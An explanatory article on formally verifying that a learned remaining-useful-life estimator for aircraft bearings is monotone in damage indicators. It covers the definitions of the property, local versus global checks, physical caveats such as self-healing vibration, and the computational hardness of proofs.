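# Verifying that a learned remaining-life estimator is monotone: global proofs and local checks on test points

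## What does a remaining-life estimator do, and why should its output fall as damage grows?

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the operating time a component has left before it fails or needs replacement. Engineers estimate it for parts that wear out gradually and measurably, such as bearings, hydraulic pumps, gearboxes and aircraft engines. A component often counts as failed before it breaks. Kefalas, for example, defines RUL as the time until an index of the component's condition leaves the operating limits the user has set, so a bearing can reach the end of its useful life while it still turns.

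The estimate matters because maintenance planners act on it. Corrective maintenance waits for a fault to appear. Preventive maintenance follows a timetable that designers typically fix in advance. *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) points out that this timetable can become unsuitable once the equipment works under conditions the designers did not foresee. Predictive maintenance schedules the work from a forecast for the individual component, so an airline can leave a healthy bearing in place and remove a worn one early.

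Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, built a remaining-life estimator for mechanical bearings and released it so that other researchers could try their verification tools on it. Kirov and Rollini describe the estimator, a convolutional neural network (explained below), in *Benchmark* (2024). It was also the case study in *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a joint project with EASA, the European aviation regulator, where its output supports maintenance on the ground.

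### From vibration readings to a number of hours

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft. As the bearing's surfaces crack and flake, the machine vibrates more, and an accelerometer on the bearing's housing records the vibration. The raw signal is large. In PHM2012, a public set of bearing recordings, each accelerometer takes 2,560 samples in a tenth of a second, every ten seconds. Engineers therefore reduce each stretch of signal to a small set of condition indicators, which are quantities computed from sensor data that track damage. Common choices are the signal's root mean square, which measures vibration energy, and its kurtosis, which grows when the signal contains sharp spikes. Lemmens, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Constraint-Guided Learning with Limited Physical Knowledge*, computed 32 such quantities for their bearing estimator and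 kept the 16 most informative about remaining useful life.

Condition indicators are noisy. *Contending Remaining Useful Life Algorithms*, a paper on helicopter gearboxes, treats each one as a random quantity with its own distribution, so two readings taken at the same level of wear will differ. A single reading is therefore a poor guide, and most estimators instead take as input a time window, which is a block of consecutive readings of all indicators. DeVol, Saldana and Fu feed windows to a network for turbofan engines. The Collins networks also take windows, which hold between 400 and 800 numbers. Twenty indicators over forty time steps, for example, would make 800.

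To learn how windows relate to remaining life, a network needs run-to-failure data, which are recordings that start with a working component and continue until it fails. The recordings must include the failure because the correct label for each moment is found by counting back from it. MathWorks' *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Network*, a worked example that Kirov and Rollini cite, uses simulated records of 100 engines. The first engine's labels start at 191 operating cycles and drop by one per cycle. The example then caps every label at 150, so that the network treats all engines with more life than that as equal and focuses on the cycles closer to failure.

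Such data are hard to get for aircraft. de Pater and Mitici observe that preventive maintenance often removes parts before they fail, which leaves too few failures to train on. *Contending Remaining Useful Life Algorithms* says that one aircraft gearbox with 22 shafts and 15 gears would need at least 552 training cases, counting the different ways each part can fail, and that damaging parts on purpose to produce them is impractical. Laboratories can wear out single bearings on a rig. One of the two datasets Lemmens and colleagues used comes from bearings that ran at 2,000 revolutions per minute under a load of nine kilonewtons until vibration peaks passed 20 g. They trained on two runs from it.

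A convolutional network turns a window of readings into one number, the remaining-life estimate. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a short list of weights that slides along the time axis. At every position, the filter multiplies the readings beneath it by its weights and adds the results, so the sum is large wherever the readings form a matching pattern, such as a steady climb. The network then replaces any negative sum with zero. A unit that outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network made of such units is a ReLU network. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layers combine the results into the estimate. The MathWorks example has five convolutional layers, from 32 filters that span 5 time steps to 512 filters that span 15.

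The three Collins networks follow this general plan and have between 60,000 and 262,000 adjustable weights. They compute essentially only weighted sums and the cut at zero, so the estimate is piecewise linear, meaning that it follows straight lines as the readings change, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Verification programs use this structure. However, it doesn't restrict the direction of the slopes, so the estimate may fall with rising vibration on one piece and climb with it on the next.

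### Why engineers want the estimate to fall

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) lists monotonicity among the requirements for the Collins estimator. Informally, this means that when indicators of damage rise, the estimate should fall, or at least not increase, because damage such as a crack in a bearing does not repair itself. A bearing that shakes harder than another of the same type under the same load is, other things being equal, closer to failure.

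The practical reason the estimate should fall as damage grows is that planners use it to schedule maintenance. Suppose an airline replaces a bearing at the first overnight stop after its estimate drops below 50 hours. A bearing with an estimate of 45 hours is due for replacement tonight. During the day's last flight, its vibration gets worse and the estimate rises to 70 hours, so the added damage postpones the replacement. If the estimates were somewhat too high for all bearings, planners could subtract a safety margin, but a margin helps much less when the error grows with the damage.

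This matters more as operators rely more on the estimate. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Collins hopes for benefits including longer intervals between inspections and the removal of some service operations. Those inspections would also catch a bearing that the estimator had wrongly rated as healthy. Collins also mentions using the estimate in flight to inform pilots about a component's state.

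The requirement has limits because maintenance can improve a component's condition. Fresh lubricant, for example, may quieten a bearing. Lemmens and colleagues, whose models assume that RUL only decreases over time, say that self-healing and changing operating conditions would call for a looser assumption. A requirement stated in terms of indicators such as vibration suits these cases better than one stated in terms of time. If vibration drops after a service, the estimate may rise without violating the requirement, which concerns what happens when vibration goes up.

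Monotonicity in an indicator is useful only to the extent that the indicator tracks damage, so an engineer has to decide which inputs the requirement covers. Higher vibration energy is an obvious sign of damage. Signal skewness, which is also among the 32 quantities that Lemmens and colleagues computed, has no direction that means more damage for every kind of damage. Even a sensible indicator can barely change for most of a component's life. In one PHM2012 bearing, vibration energy stayed low and fairly constant until shortly before failure, and a model that Lemmens and colleagues trained to follow it, without using the RUL labels, gave poor estimates.

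### What an average error can hide

Developers usually judge an estimator by its average error on test recordings, which they keep out of training. Salinas-Camus and colleagues note that recent prognostics research has concentrated increasingly on driving this error down. In the MathWorks example, the error comes to about 17 cycles when averaged over the 100 test engines. (The measure is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

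An error of that size can easily cause reversals. If two engines have 60 and 40 cycles left, estimates of 45 and 55 are each off by only 15 cycles, less than the example's average error, but they put the engines in the wrong order. Training doesn't directly penalize this, because it compares each window's estimate only with that window's label, never with the estimate for a more or less damaged window.

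Lemmens and colleagues trained two networks on data from real bearings, one in the ordinary way and the other with an added penalty whenever its estimate rose from one time step to the next. On a PHM2012 test bearing, with life scaled to run from 1 down to 0, the ordinary network had an average error of 0.165 and the penalised one 0.183. That gap is smaller than the spread between repeated training runs, so error alone gave no reason to prefer the penalised network. But the ordinary network's estimates rose for part of the run before falling, which the researchers call physically impossible, and adding the penalty removed that rise.

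Their experiment concerns estimates that rise over time, which is a related but slightly different fault. From one window of a bearing's data to the next, some readings go up, others go down by chance, and the load may shift. To see whether the estimate responds correctly to damage, one would want two windows in which some indicators are higher and none is lower. With hundreds of noisy numbers per window, a test set will rarely contain such a pair. An estimator could therefore break the requirement in many places without any recorded pair of windows revealing it.

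Monotonicity does not guarantee accuracy either. Lemmens and colleagues tried another training method whose estimates, on a bearing from their second dataset, fell much more consistently than the ordinary network's, but its error was 0.247, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary network. A model that outputs 100 hours for every window never raises its estimate as damage grows, but it is useless. Engineers therefore have to establish accuracy and monotonicity separately.

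### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network has some property for all inputs in a given set. The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, has included the Collins estimator since 2022. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) first described it as a benchmark. The 2026 contest used the three networks in 62 separate problems, with a combined time limit of six hours.

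Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property combines a condition on the input with a condition that the output must then meet. For example, one family of Collins properties gives ranges for the readings and a range within which the estimate must stay. Another covers monotonicity around individual test windows, with shifts of 5 to 20 per cent in the readings.

- **Proved.** The property holds for every input that meets the condition, including the inputs that nobody has ever recorded or tried.
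- **Counterexample.** The verifier has found a concrete input that breaks the property. For monotonicity this amounts to two windows, of which the more damaged one gets the higher estimate.
- **No verdict.** Time ran out, or the verifier's approximations were too coarse to decide. The property may be true or false.

A missing verdict may reflect only the limits of the verifier, so it isn't necessarily a warning about the network. A better program, or the same one with another hour, might prove the property. The scoring at VNN-COMP distinguishes a missing verdict from a counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, no verdict earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

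Counterexamples are also much easier to check than proofs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input and look at the output. A proof can't be checked this way, so confidence in it depends on the verifier's method and the quality of its code. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to support its claim, because it can produce a counterexample.

Running the model on test inputs can also find a counterexample, and several verifiers try a quick search of this sort before attempting a proof. But testing cannot prove that no counterexample exists. Because readings vary continuously, even ten thousand test windows without a fault leave infinitely many untried. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples inputs, refines the most suspicious ones, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay within bounds. Its developer calls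 these results "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that the search may have missed a violation.

Conventional software testers partly address this problem by measuring how much of the program's code their tests exercise. This measure loses its value for neural networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins, notes that full coverage is too easy to reach and does not detect unintended behaviour. Almost any input runs the code for every layer, and that code is the same whether the weights are good or bad.

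"All inputs" still needs a boundary, because a bearing estimator's response to vibration that would already have destroyed the machine doesn't matter. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the developers intend the model to work, such as the loads, speeds and indicator values they expect in service. The estimator has to meet its requirements for every input in this domain, whether or not the training data contain similar ones. Cofer draws attention to inputs that lie inside the domain but "between" the training points, where the network's response results from its training and there is no recording to check it against.

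## How is the requirement written as a mathematical property?

The informal rule that the estimate should fall when indicators of damage rise is too vague for a verifier because it doesn't specify which indicators rise, by how much, or what happens to the other inputs. Researchers usually specify these details with a property called partial monotonicity, which is "partial" because it covers only some of the inputs.

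Let x be a time window and f(x) the network's estimate for it, in hours. The entries of x fall into two groups: damage indicators, such as vibration energy, and all other inputs, such as load or speed. The estimator is monotone if

f(x') ≤ f(x)

for every pair of permitted windows in which x' is at least as high as x in every damage indicator and equal to x in everything else. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the same definition for functions that should rise with their inputs, so their inequality points the other way. Their permitted range is a box, meaning that each input has its own lower and upper limit. For a bearing estimator, the operational design domain would supply these limits. When the inequality holds for every such pair in the whole range, the estimator has global monotonicity.

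Suppose two windows have the same load, speed and kurtosis, but the second has higher vibration energy. The network must not give the second window a higher remaining-life estimate. If the second window also has lower kurtosis, the definition doesn't apply, and either window may get the higher estimate. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same entry-by-entry comparison, called the componentwise order.

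### Choices behind the definition

Engineers first have to decide which inputs count as damage indicators. Ladner and colleagues mention the flight phase, the mission and the environment as possible extra inputs to a remaining-life estimator. None of these measures damage, so the comparison holds them equal. Other inputs track damage but in the opposite direction. *A Novel Health Indicator Based on Cointegration for Rolling Bearings’ Run-To-Failure Process* (Li, Li and Yu, 2019) distinguishes energy features, which tend to rise as a fault deepens, from complexity features, which tend to fall because the vibration becomes more regular. An engineer can include a complexity feature by reversing its sign.

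Indicators computed from the same signal cannot always vary independently. The crest factor, one of the 32 quantities that Lemmens and colleagues computed, is the signal's peak divided by its root mean square (RMS). If a network takes the peak, the RMS and the crest factor as separate inputs, the RMS of a real signal cannot rise while the other two stay the same. The definition still covers this case, so a verifier may return a counterexample that no bearing could produce. Developers could exclude impossible combinations from the permitted range, but here they would have to require that the peak equal the RMS times the crest factor. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, the Collins researchers encode their properties as linear constraints, which cannot express such a product exactly.

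A window of 20 indicators over 40 time steps contains 40 readings of vibration energy. The definition above treats each reading as a separate input, so x' may exceed x in one reading or in all 40, and by different amounts. This is the strictest version of the requirement, and it can rule out sensible estimates. For example, vibration might climb steadily to some level in one window and stay at that level throughout another. The steady window is at least as high at every time step, so its estimate must not be higher than the climbing window's. But the bearing with the climbing vibration may well be closer to failure, because its condition is getting worse quickly. A weaker version avoids this conflict by requiring only that the estimate not rise when all 40 readings go up by the same amount, which preserves the shape of the curve.

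Engineers may also allow a tolerance, because no planner will act on a rise of one minute. The inequality then becomes f(x') ≤ f(x) + ε, where ε is the largest rise they accept. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) instead uses ε to make the requirement stricter. The output of an "ε-monotonic" network must change in the right direction at a rate of at least ε with respect to each covered input. That version would suit few remaining-life estimators. When training labels are capped, as in the MathWorks engine example, a well-trained network gives nearly the same estimate for all healthy engines. A flat stretch like this satisfies f(x') ≤ f(x) but violates any version that requires a strict fall.

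### The same requirement in terms of slopes

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input range divides into regions, and within each region the estimate changes at a constant rate, or slope, as any one input rises. The network is globally monotone exactly when the slope in every damage indicator is zero or negative in every region, so the property can be stated without comparing pairs of windows.

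If a slope is positive in some region, two nearby windows inside that region break the requirement. Conversely, if no slope is positive, we can go from x to x' by raising one indicator at a time. Each step may cross several regions, and in each of them the estimate falls or stays level. The estimate can't jump at the border between two regions, because a ReLU network is continuous. It therefore can't be higher at x' than at x. This argument requires every intermediate window to lie within the permitted range, which is always true if the range is a box.

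Liu and colleagues show how to compute the slope for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has one weight on the indicator and another on its own output. The slope is the sum of the products of these two weights over the units that are switched on, so it changes only where a unit switches on or off.

The slope condition has to hold across the whole range, so plots around a single test point can miss violations. These plots commonly vary one input at a time. Liu and colleagues tried this with a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending risk scores, in which 4 of the 13 inputs should have a monotone effect. For one record, all four curves looked right, but changing several of the inputs together violated the requirement.

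For example, let a and b be two damage indicators between 0 and 1, and let the estimate be 100 − 10a − 10b + 30·max(0, a+b−1) hours. At a = b = 0 the estimate is 100 hours. Raising either indicator alone to 1 lowers it to 90, but raising both to 1 increases it to 110. Checking the slopes reveals the fault, since both are +20 wherever a+b exceeds 1. The two single-input curves miss it because each holds the other indicator at 0, so a+b never exceeds 1.

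### Anchored and pairwise checks

A local check applies the requirement to a small part of the input range, usually around a window from the test set. It can take two forms that sound alike.

- **Anchored local check.** Fix one test window and raise its damage indicators by up to a set amount. No window reached in this way may get a higher estimate than the test window.
- **Pairwise local check.** Take a small region around the test window. Every ordered pair of windows within this region must have its estimates in the right order.

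The anchored check compares every other estimate with one known number, the estimate for the test window. Liu and colleagues call a similar property "individual monotonicity", though they set no limit on how far the inputs may move. They wanted the property for fairness, so that an applicant would not do better by having a worse record. The Collins properties at VNN-COMP also start from a given point and shift its readings.

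In the pairwise check, both windows vary. *vPALs* (He, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a network that predicts how slowly a program will run on a shared cluster of computers. For any two inputs within the given bounds, the one with more pressure on the processors and disks must get a prediction at least as high. VNN-COMP also has pairwise properties, in the NN4Sys benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, this benchmark includes networks that estimate the size of database results or choose the quality of a video stream, and the larger of two inputs should produce the larger output.

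A toy network shows that the two checks can disagree. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, damage d and load u, and its estimate in hours is

f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6).

When d+u is below 1.6, the last term is zero and the estimate falls by 60 hours per unit of damage. Above 1.6, the last term adds 80 hours per unit of damage, so the estimate rises by 20 hours per unit instead. The faulty region is a triangle in the corner of the square where damage and load are both high. Its two short sides have length 0.4, so it covers 8 per cent of the square.

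Now take a test point with damage 0.55 and load 0.9. Keeping the load fixed gives these estimates:

| Damage | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (hours) | 67 | 64 | 61 | 58 | 59 | 64 |

An anchored check that raises damage by up to 0.2 covers the values from 0.55 to 0.75. It passes because no estimate in that range exceeds the starting value of 67 hours. A pairwise check over the same range fails because the estimate rises from 58 hours at damage 0.70 to 59 hours at 0.75. The anchored check misses this rise because it starts nine hours below the starting value. A larger shift would not catch it either, since the estimate is only 64 hours even at maximum damage.

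Anchoring the check at damage 0.68 instead would have caught the fault, because the estimate there is 59.2 hours and rises to 61.6 when damage increases by 0.2. Whether an anchored check finds a fault depends on how close the test point is to it. A pairwise check finds any rise inside its region, wherever the test point is. If the pairwise check passes, the anchored check must also pass for all shifts within that region, because the pairwise check covers every pair there that includes the test point.

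In the faulty triangle, the toy network's estimate also rises with load, at 80 hours per unit. Neither check would detect this, because load is not a damage indicator and stays fixed in every comparison. Engineers who want the estimate to respond sensibly to load need a separate requirement.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse with it

**Stability** limits how much the estimate may rise or fall when the input changes slightly. Cofer describes it as whether small disturbances around a data point can cause large deviations in the output. Cofer reserves "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, while Ladner and colleagues use the word for Collins properties in which 2 to 16 inputs are perturbed by 5 to 40 per cent around a test point.

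Neither stability nor monotonicity implies the other. In the toy network, changing damage by 0.05 moves the estimate by at most three hours, so the network would meet a stability limit of five hours for such changes even though it is not monotone in its faulty corner. An estimator that drops from 100 hours to 10 as damage passes a narrow threshold is monotone but unstable.

**An indicator's own upward trend** is a property of the data, independent of any estimator. MathWorks' *Feature Selection for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* uses "monotonicity" for a score from 0 to 1 that measures how consistently an indicator rises, or falls, as a machine approaches failure. A common formula for such a score divides the absolute difference between the numbers of upward and downward steps by the total number of steps. An indicator that rises 70 times and falls 30 times scores 0.4. MathWorks recommends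 choosing inputs by this score along with trendability, which compares an indicator's course across machines, and prognosability, which measures how little its value at failure varies. *Masked Self-Supervision for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction in Machine Tools* (2022) uses a monotonicity score to select from 21 engine sensors.

*Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) builds the trend into a bearing indicator by training the network that produces it under a monotonicity constraint. A high monotonicity score for an indicator doesn't show that an estimator uses it correctly, since a network can respond in the wrong direction even to a perfectly rising input. In a note, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* distinguishes monotonicity of an indicator's values within a window from monotonicity of RUL with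 respect to the indicator.

The training penalty in the previous section is based on the property that the estimate never rises over time. Lemmens and colleagues write this as ŷᵢ₊₁ ≤ ŷᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the estimate at time step i. The toy network satisfies it on every run at a constant load of 0.5 in which damage only grows, because d+u never exceeds 1.5 there. Recordings made at that load would therefore never reveal the network's fault at high load. A monotone estimator can also violate the property, for example by raising its estimate after fresh lubricant quietens a bearing.

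Lemmens and colleagues also tested a rule closer to the requirement. Under this rule, the estimate and the vibration energy should not move in the same direction from one time step to the next. In symbols, this is (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ₊₁)(RMSᵢ − RMSᵢ₊₁) ≤ 0. But this rule too applies only to consecutive windows of a recorded run, and it does not hold the other inputs fixed.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

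All of these definitions assume that a higher indicator means more damage and a shorter life. For bearings, it is fairly safe to assume that damage only accumulates. El-Thalji and Jantunen, in *A descriptive model of wear evolution in rolling bearings*, describe mechanisms that can speed up or slow down wear, but slower wear still adds damage. The assumption that the indicator rises with damage is less reliable.

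Bearings tested at the University of Cincinnati illustrate the problem. According to *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality* (2025), their vibration increases when a crack or flake appears on the surface, decreases as continued rolling smooths the defect's edges, and increases again once the damage spreads. Engineers sometimes call the dip "self-healing", although the bearing has not healed. Kim and Park (2025), in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Bearings via Semi-Supervised Transfer Learning*, report that most bearing vibration data show this pattern near the end of life, and warn that the pattern can cause significant errors in RUL prediction.

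Suppose a bearing has 60 hours left when its vibration first peaks and 40 hours left during the later dip, and the two windows differ only in vibration energy. The window at the peak has the higher indicator, so a monotone estimator must not give it the higher estimate, even though the bearing had more life left then. An accurate estimator would therefore break the requirement. A monotone estimator has to be wrong by at least 10 hours on one of the two windows, and it can keep the larger error to 10 hours only by answering 50 for both.

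The conflict arises only if each of the windows' other inputs is equal or ordered the same way. Kim and Park observed that, as the fault developed, almost all the bearings they examined gained energy at high frequencies where there had been little before. If the network also takes high-frequency energy as a damage indicator, the window from the dip may have more of that energy but less overall vibration than the other window. The two windows are then no longer an ordered pair, so the requirement does not prevent the network from ranking them correctly.

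Vibration energy also tracks remaining life better in some sets of bearings than in others. Lemmens and colleagues added their energy rule as a training penalty and tested it on two bearings from their private dataset, in which vibration grew steadily. The average error fell from 0.156 to 0.134 on one bearing and from 0.135 to 0.097 on the other, with life scaled as before. On the PHM2012 bearing whose vibration rose only near failure, the strongest version of the penalty raised the error from 0.165 to 0.225. The energy rule is not identical to the monotonicity requirement, but these results suggest that engineers should check the physical assumption for each type of bearing and each indicator before they try to verify that a model satisfies it.

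Load can also make an indicator misleading. A bearing vibrates more when it carries more load or turns faster, even if its condition hasn't changed. If the network has no input for load, this extra vibration counts as damage under the requirement. The estimate may then drop when the load rises and recover when the load falls.

Benchmark data can hide such difficulties. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that every engine in its dataset runs to catastrophic failure, and that degradation never stops or reverses. It adds that one of its model's assumptions needs a new derivation wherever a degraded part can be repaired or can stabilise. The monotonicity requirement needs similar care, because a stabilised defect may produce strong vibration for a long time, so a noisier bearing could outlast a quieter one whose defect is growing.

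### Smoothing, load and tolerance as remedies

One remedy is to replace the raw indicator with one that dips less. *State Space Formulation of Nonlinear Vibration Responses* uses the average of all RMS readings since the start of the run. If the readings are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the raw indicator dips after the fifth reading, but the running average keeps rising, from 1.6 to about 1.8 and then 2.3. However, the average lags behind the readings, reaching only 2.3 when the latest reading is 5, and it still falls whenever a new reading is below it. The highest reading so far can never fall, but if it were used as the indicator, one faulty spike would permanently mark the bearing as damaged, and the indicator would not drop after fresh lubricant was added.

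Li and colleagues merged RMS with a complexity feature into one indicator. Across eleven run-to-failure recordings, it stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. Kim and Park compared the vibration's frequency spectrum with that of the same bearing when healthy. They normalised the spectrum to reduce the effect of overall energy, which rises and falls during self-healing.

The verifier examines the network, which takes such processed indicators as input, so a proof covers the indicators and not the raw vibration. If the indicator is a running average, the result also holds for the raw readings. Raising a reading never lowers the average, so an estimate that never rises with the average never rises with the reading either. The result doesn't extend to the raw readings if the indicator is a normalised spectrum, because doubling the energy at every frequency leaves the spectrum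 unchanged, and adding energy at one frequency reduces every other frequency's share.

Load must be handled differently, by making it an input and comparing only windows with equal load. The physical assumption is most plausible under those conditions. *A different method of fault feature extraction under noise disturbance* argues that the ideal degradation curve should rise monotonically in a test with a constant force of 12 kilonewtons, because the bearing wears continuously. Load can also change within a window, so two windows are comparable only if their loads match at every time step. The requirement then covers how a bearing responds to extra vibration under a given sequence of loads.

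A tolerance can allow for small dips and noise. In the smoothed-defect example, however, an accurate estimator gives 60 hours at the peak and 40 in the dip, so it would need a tolerance of 20 hours to pass. That is far too loose for a planner who replaces bearings at 50 hours. With that tolerance, the check would also miss every violation in the toy network, where the largest rise is 8 hours, from 64 to 72 at full load.

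## Why is monotonicity over the whole input range hard to prove?

Once engineers have chosen the damage indicators and the permitted range, global monotonicity is a yes-or-no question about one fixed network. The weights can be inspected and each estimate takes a fraction of a second to compute, but the permitted range contains infinitely many ordered pairs of windows, so a proof can't check them one at a time. Some of the obstacles to a proof are theoretical and may never affect a network trained on bearing data, while others arise as soon as a verifier is run on an ordinary network.

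### Checking monotonicity can mean solving a logic puzzle

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier for ReLU networks and argued that the problem it solves is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them, and researchers have searched for decades without finding one.

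Katz and colleagues' argument translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Every variable in a puzzle is true or false, and the solver has to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its output shows whether all clauses hold. Because network inputs vary continuously, the construction also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added two units per input to do this, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units allow every value from 0 to 1. They repaired the proof with units that compute the input's distance from ½, which equals ½ only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

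These results are about the output for a single input, but a short construction extends them to monotonicity. Take any network g, add an input t between 0 and 1, and define

F(x,t) = max(0, g(x) + t − 1).

Let F(x, t) = max(0, g(x) + t − 1), where g is a ReLU network and t is a damage indicator between 0 and 1, so F must never rise with t. If g is zero or negative for every x, F is zero everywhere and meets this requirement. If g is positive for some x, say 0.3, then F rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.3 at t = 1 and violates it. F therefore meets the requirement exactly when g is never positive, so any program that decides monotonicity could also decide whether g is ever positive, after adding one input and one unit to g. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that this second question is hard even when g has a single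 hidden layer.

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can therefore be checked quickly, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction that is almost the same as F, with the direction reversed. Its g is built from a 3-SAT problem. An input above ½ makes its variable true to some degree, and an input below ½ makes it false to some degree. Each clause's value is the sum of the degrees to which its three literals are true, capped at 1, and the network adds up these values. With m clauses, the total reaches m only at a solution. If there is no solution, the total never exceeds m − 1, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. Setting g to the amount above m −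 1 gives a network that passes the monotonicity check exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

ReLU networks are the easier case. The 2026 paper shows that for networks with smooth S-shaped units, the problem is hard for a complexity class that contains co-NP and is probably larger. Wurm sees this as the reason existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes return no verdict.

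Monotonicity can still be hard to prove in the worst case when the input range is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved their hardness result for any region with nonzero volume, however small. The networks in their proof initially have no constant terms, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If such a network is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding constant terms can move the origin into any small box. A local check around a test point can therefore be hard too, although in practice it is usually much easier.

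In the worst case, no method is fast on every network unless many other problems also have fast solutions. A particular bearing estimator may still be easy to verify, since there is no reason to expect training on vibration data to produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. In theory, it might have had to consider both states of all 300 units, but it never came close to that depth and could discard large parts of the search.

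The problem can be hard even without finely tuned weights. Wurm cites work by Soltanalian showing that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier can be fast on average even when random noise has shifted every weight in the network. No theorem establishes where trained estimators fall between these extremes, so engineers have to find out by running a verifier.

### The property compares two runs of the network

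A typical verification property concerns one run of the estimator, such as a requirement that the estimate stay between 0 and 200 hours for every permitted window. Monotonicity relates the estimates from two runs, f(x) and f(x'), and both windows vary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, explain that properties of several runs are called hyperproperties, and those that take two runs to violate are called 2-safety properties.

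Self-composition is the general way to handle properties that compare two runs of a network. The verifier gives two copies of the network separate inputs and treats the pair as one larger network. The order of the two windows becomes a condition on the larger network's input, and the order of the two estimates becomes a condition on its output. This turns a question about two runs into an ordinary question about one run. Wurm's 2025 proof relies on the same step.

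Using two copies of the network doubles the number of units. A network with 20 ReLU units has about a million combinations of on and off states, while two copies have about a trillion. A statement about complexity can therefore give the wrong impression of the work involved. Wurm writes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, whereas Liu and colleagues call monotonicity the greater challenge because it concerns the whole domain. Both are right, because two problems can belong to the same complexity class even if one involves a network twice as large and a far wider input range.

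Global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs get similar outputs, also compares two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks, which they attributed to both the second copy of the network and the unrestricted input range. In 2026, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues still described verification across several runs as "much underexplored" in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard file format could not express a property that applies one network several times until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

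Some of the doubling is avoidable. If the permitted range is a box, it is enough to check the effect of raising one reading at a time, so the second window needs only one new variable. But the second run still has its own units that can be on or off, and handling those states takes most of the computation. Checking slopes instead of pairs of windows removes the second run. In a network with several hidden layers, however, the slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path counts only if every unit along it is on. Liu and colleagues warn that the direct version of their method for deep networks may need so many on/off variables that it becomes intractable. An anchored local check also avoids the second run, and it takes less computation than the slope method.

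#### What separate bounds lose

A verifier that computes bounds for each run separately doesn't account for how the two windows are related. In the toy network from the previous section, f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6), suppose load is fixed at 0.5 and damage ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The last term is then zero, so the estimate falls from 76 hours to 64 as damage rises. But if all we know is that both estimates lie in that range, their difference could be anything from −12 to 12 hours, so we can't rule out a violation of up to 12 hours.

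The bound of +12 comes from pairing an estimate of 76 hours for the more damaged window with 64 for the less damaged one. That would require the more damaged window to have damage 0.4 and the other 0.6, which contradicts their order. If we track both runs together, the difference between the estimates is −60 times the increase in damage. The increase is between 0 and 0.2, so the difference is between −12 and 0, and monotonicity holds.

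The same idea works layer by layer. Fukuda and colleagues describe verifiers that bound the difference between the two runs at every unit, as well as the values in each run. The calculation is exact at a weighted sum, because the constant terms cancel and the difference between the sums is the weighted sum of the differences. At a ReLU unit, the verifier loses some information. If the unit's input is 0.2 higher in the second run, its output can be higher by anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on whether the unit is off in both runs, on in both, or switches between them.

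That loss can produce false alarms. Take a second toy network with damage as its only input:

h(d) = 100 − 20d − 50·max(0, d−0.4) + 50·max(0, d−0.6).

This estimate falls gently, then steeply between 0.4 and 0.6, then gently again, so it is monotone. If damage rises by 0.2, the first term lowers the estimate by 4 hours. A verifier that bounds each unit's change separately must allow for the first unit's output staying the same while the second unit's output rises by 0.2, which adds 10 hours. It therefore cannot rule out a rise of 6 hours, although the estimate always falls by at least 4.

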